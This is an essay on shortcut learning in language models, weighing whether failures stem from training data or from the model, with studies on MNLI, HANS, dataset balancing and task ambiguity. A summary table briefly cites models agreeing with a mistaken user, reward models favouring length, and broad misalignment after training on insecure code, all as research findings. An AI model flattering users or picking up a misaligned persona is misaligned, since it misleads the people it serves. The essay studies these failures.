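### The case against the signal

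Suppose a developer wants a model to detect word overlap and trains it on sentence pairs in which overlap and entailment always occur together. If the model learns to judge entailment instead, entailment is the "spurious" feature. A developer who wants to detect entailment could use exactly the same sentences and labels. The pairs alone don't show which feature the developer intended, so learning either one is not an error as far as the training data can show.

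Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that no one can meaningfully define a spurious correlation without knowledge of the subject. His example involves reviews such as "the pizza was amazing". If, say, 60 percent of reviews containing "pizza" are positive, a table of words and labels could show the same figure for "amazing". We regard only "pizza" as misleading because we know that replacing it with "movie" would usually leave the reviewer's verdict unchanged.

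Tests for shortcuts rely on the same kind of knowledge. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), an invariance test changes a property that an analyst "believes should be causally irrelevant" and checks whether the model's answer changes.

### Whether balanced data can remove shortcuts

If the data are at fault, an obvious remedy is to balance them so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue for a very strict standard, under which no single word in a test of language understanding should carry information about the label, because negation or sarcasm can reverse the effect of any word, even "amazing". In a yes-or-no task, the label should be "yes" for half of the examples that contain a given word.

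They also model how datasets come to violate this standard. A writer thinks of examples from a balanced source, but discards an example with probability *r* if it combines a certain word with the label "no". Among the examples with that word that remain, the share labelled "yes" is

1 / (2 − *r*).

When *r* is 0.2, this is about 56 percent. The formula doesn't include the size of the dataset, so collecting more examples in the same way leaves the bias unchanged and only makes it easier to detect. The usual test statistic is about 1.1 if the word occurs 100 times and about 11 if it occurs 10,000 times.

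Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that balancing single words isn't enough. Their example is a four-text sentiment dataset.

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so the data meet Gardner and colleagues' standard. But a model can memorise the two-word phrases and then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". A developer could prevent this by also adding each phrase with the opposite label, such as "very good" labelled negative, but then nothing would predict the label and a model couldn't learn what "not" does. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether any intermediate amount of balancing avoids both problems.

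They also argue that some of these correlations are worth learning. For example, people usually like receiving gifts, and a reader without further context should assume so.

Balancing a word across labels doesn't make it irrelevant to the label. Eisenstein points out that if positive and negative reviews both use negation half the time, "delicious" appears equally often in each. Yet replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" still reverses the review's sentiment. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) likewise argues that the label depends on many features that researchers call spurious, so a model shouldn't learn to ignore them.

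*When More is Less* (2023) examines medical models trained on data from two hospitals. If a disease is more common at one hospital, a model can use signs of the hospital to predict the disease. Balancing the disease rates between the hospitals often improved accuracy for the group of patients on which the model did worst, but not always, partly because balancing discarded data. It helped more consistently when the datasets being compared were the same size.

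Schwartz and Stanovsky make a good case that balancing can't remove every shortcut. They accept that it can remove some, and a developer worried about one shortcut only needs to break that correlation. But the developer has to know about the shortcut first, and fixing it can create another, as when BERT learned to reject passives after training on added HANS pairs.

### The case against the model

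MNLI did contain counterexamples, and some learners made more use of them than others. RoBERTa-large, for example, did better on HANS than BERT-base after the same fine-tuning. McCoy and colleagues also trained three older models on MNLI alone. One of them, SPINN, did markedly better than the other two on misleading subsequences and clauses, and McCoy and colleagues concluded that MNLI contains some evidence against the heuristics. But SPINN's input included a parse tree for each sentence, which the other two lacked. SPINN also rejected more of the valid clauses, so part of its gain may have come from answering "entailment" less often.

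Prior training can make a similar difference when a model learns from examples in a prompt. Si and colleagues found that base GPT-3 tended to use surface cues in yes-or-no questions about a passage, as it did in entailment tasks. On the yes-or-no questions, the instruction-tuned version used the actual answer instead.

The training method may matter too. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) put shortcuts into 10 or 90 percent of the training data for Llama 3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In one dataset, for example, only the correct answers contained an irrelevant date. On several document question-answering tasks, models trained with ordinary fine-tuning were often 40 to 48 percent accurate, while those trained with DPO or KTO, another method that learns from good and bad answers, were 30 to 34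 percent accurate. DPO and KTO did better than ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics.

This comparison doesn't hold the training signal quite constant, because DPO and KTO train on incorrect answers as well as correct ones. Accuracy also didn't always fall when the shortcut became more common, so the gaps between methods may have little to do with shortcuts.

People often understand a task after a few examples, but this is weaker evidence against the model than it might seem, because people can fail when the examples are ambiguous. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, gave people and language models the same ambiguous examples. Each sentence had two properties that could explain its label, such as whether it was about a person and whether the scene was indoors. Participants saw one example of each class and labelled a third sentence. When the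 instruction withheld the name of the category, they scored about 50 percent on most tasks, no better than guessing. When it named the category, they were perfect on all but one of the six tasks.

Negation was the exception without a named category, and people identified it every time. They evidently have an inductive bias of their own, which helped them here but would have misled them if the intended property had been the competing one, whether the sentence contained a proper name.

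In a longer version, participants labelled 20 sentences and learned the right answer after each one. If the two properties vary independently, the first five sentences have only a 1 in 16 chance of fitting both rules. People still did clearly worse than an ideal learner, and worse than text-davinci-002, the best model in this test. Tamkin and colleagues caution that the participants may have been tired or distracted, but people can also fail to use evidence in a training signal.

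People did better than BERT on HANS, but the comparison is unfair. They knew they were judging whether one sentence followed from another, whereas BERT had to learn that task from MNLI's labels.

People also use background knowledge that the examples don't supply. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) showed 100 participants mazes in which simulated walkers went to a pink or a yellow goal. Some walkers preferred the pink goal but went to the yellow one because they didn't know they could pass through certain squares. A standard algorithm for inferring goals inferred with high confidence that these walkers preferred yellow. The participants inferred the walkers' goals more accurately because they took this ignorance into account, though the researchers gave them a hint by asking directly whether the walker knew about the passages.

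### Four tests

A fair comparison holds one thing fixed and changes another. There are four ways to do this:

1. Give the same data to another learner. If it adopts the intended concept, the data at least allow that. With ambiguous data, however, the other learner may simply have a more convenient preference.
2. Give the same learner better data. Enough counterexamples will correct almost any model that can represent the concept, so the number it needs is more informative than the recovery itself.
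3. Keep the examples and name the concept. If the model then uses the concept, it already had it and lacked only the information that this was the one to use.
4. Give people the examples alone. If they choose the shortcut or can't decide, the examples don't express the intention even to learners who share the trainers' concepts.

In the table, a dash means that none of the experiments described so far provides the test.

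| Case | Another learner | Better data | Concept named | People, examples only | Verdict and strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap in MNLI | RoBERTa-large did better than BERT | About 400 exchanged pairs corrected BERT on subject-object exchanges | Little effect in Llama and Qwen, tested without the wording | – | Both: sparse evidence, and BERT used little of it. Fairly strong |
| Grammar tests without counterexamples | RoBERTa-base chose grammar more often than models with less pretraining | Up to 1% counterexamples was often enough | – | – | Signal left the choice open. Strong |
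| New verbs in the passive | All the models had difficulty | – | – | People followed grammatical role | Model, by a human standard. Moderate, since the models were small |
| Contests between text features | Five models ranked features similarly | Conflict examples of both kinds worked | Usually helped | Near chance on most of a similar set of tasks | Signal left the choice open. Strong |
| Length in reward models | No clean comparison, since newer models had newer data | Balancing worked on Stack but hardly on RLCD | – | – | Both. Weak |
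| Agreement with a mistaken user | A larger model with the same reward training agreed less | – | – | – | Both, if raters reward agreement. Weak |
| Boxed answers after training on mathematics | No clean comparison, since OLMo 2 was tested on other formats | – | Requests named a format but not the rule | – | Signal left the choice open, but training displaced a rule the model already followed. Moderate |
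| Searching when a tag is present | – | Shortcut mostly gone when 70% of tagged questions were factual | – | – | Signal left the choice open. Moderate |
| Broad misalignment from insecure code | Strength varied between models | A legitimate reason in the request prevented most of it | Naming the unwanted persona greatly reduced it | – | Signal left the choice open. Fairly strong |

Passive sentences give the clearest evidence that the fault lies with the models, because only people reliably extended the new verb's pattern to them by grammatical role. Still, the models' behavior was consistent with the training sentences, and they differed from people in lacking a preference for generalizing by grammatical role.

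The evidence on length implicates both the model and the training signal, so it supports only a weak conclusion about which is at fault. On WebGPT, the reward model relied on length more than the raters' choices required, but the data also contained little else that it could learn to use.

### Whether the question has an answer

One could object that the question is ill-posed, because whether the training examples are sufficient depends on which model is learning from them. Goodman's riddle suggests that examples specify a concept only for a learner that already prefers some rules to others. In the grammar tests, the same ten counterexamples were often enough for RoBERTa-base but not for models with less pretraining.

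Tamkin and colleagues changed a learner's preference directly. They fine-tuned the base GPT-3 model on 272 prompts with ambiguous examples from four of their tasks and tested it on the other two, where it did at least as well as text-davinci-002. Fine-tuning on similar prompts without the ambiguity brought no improvement. The same test examples therefore specified the task much better for the model after training on ambiguous examples than before.

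On this view, a learner *L* stops using the shortcut only after it sees some number *N*(*L*) of counterexamples, so it fails when the training data contain fewer. Developers can fix this by adding counterexamples or by making *N*(*L*) smaller, so the shortfall alone doesn't show whether the data or the learner was at fault.

It would not be right, however, to conclude that everything depends on the learner.

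Once we have named two rules, the data determine whether there are conflict examples, where the rules give different labels, and which rule the actual labels favour. If the labels favour the shortcut, no learner can both fit them as well as possible and follow the intended concept. We can therefore say whether the model or the training signal is at fault for a given pair of rules, provided we also specify which learner we are using as the standard.

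### What developers would change

If the training signal rewards the wrong thing, developers have to correct the labels, instruct the raters differently or change the reward. A more capable model might only learn the raters' mistakes more accurately.

If the training signal doesn't distinguish the intended concept from the shortcut, developers can name the concept or add examples where only one of the two is present, covering both cases. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for each behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't guarantee. Their results suggest that reducing a model's reliance on shortcuts need not lower its ordinary accuracy, since models with nearly equal scores differed widely in how much they relied on them.

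If the training signal contains enough evidence but the model doesn't use it, developers can train for longer, give the rare counterexamples more weight, or start from a model with more pretraining. They can also train the model on ambiguous tasks, as Tamkin and colleagues did, though that experiment used simple template sentences.

Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest letting a model abstain or ask a question when it is unsure. They gave RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on film reviews, the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." A reader can't tell from this whether the writer liked the film, but the model labelled it positive with 99.99 percent confidence. A model would need training to recognise such cases, for instance on examples whose correct label is "can't tell from the text".
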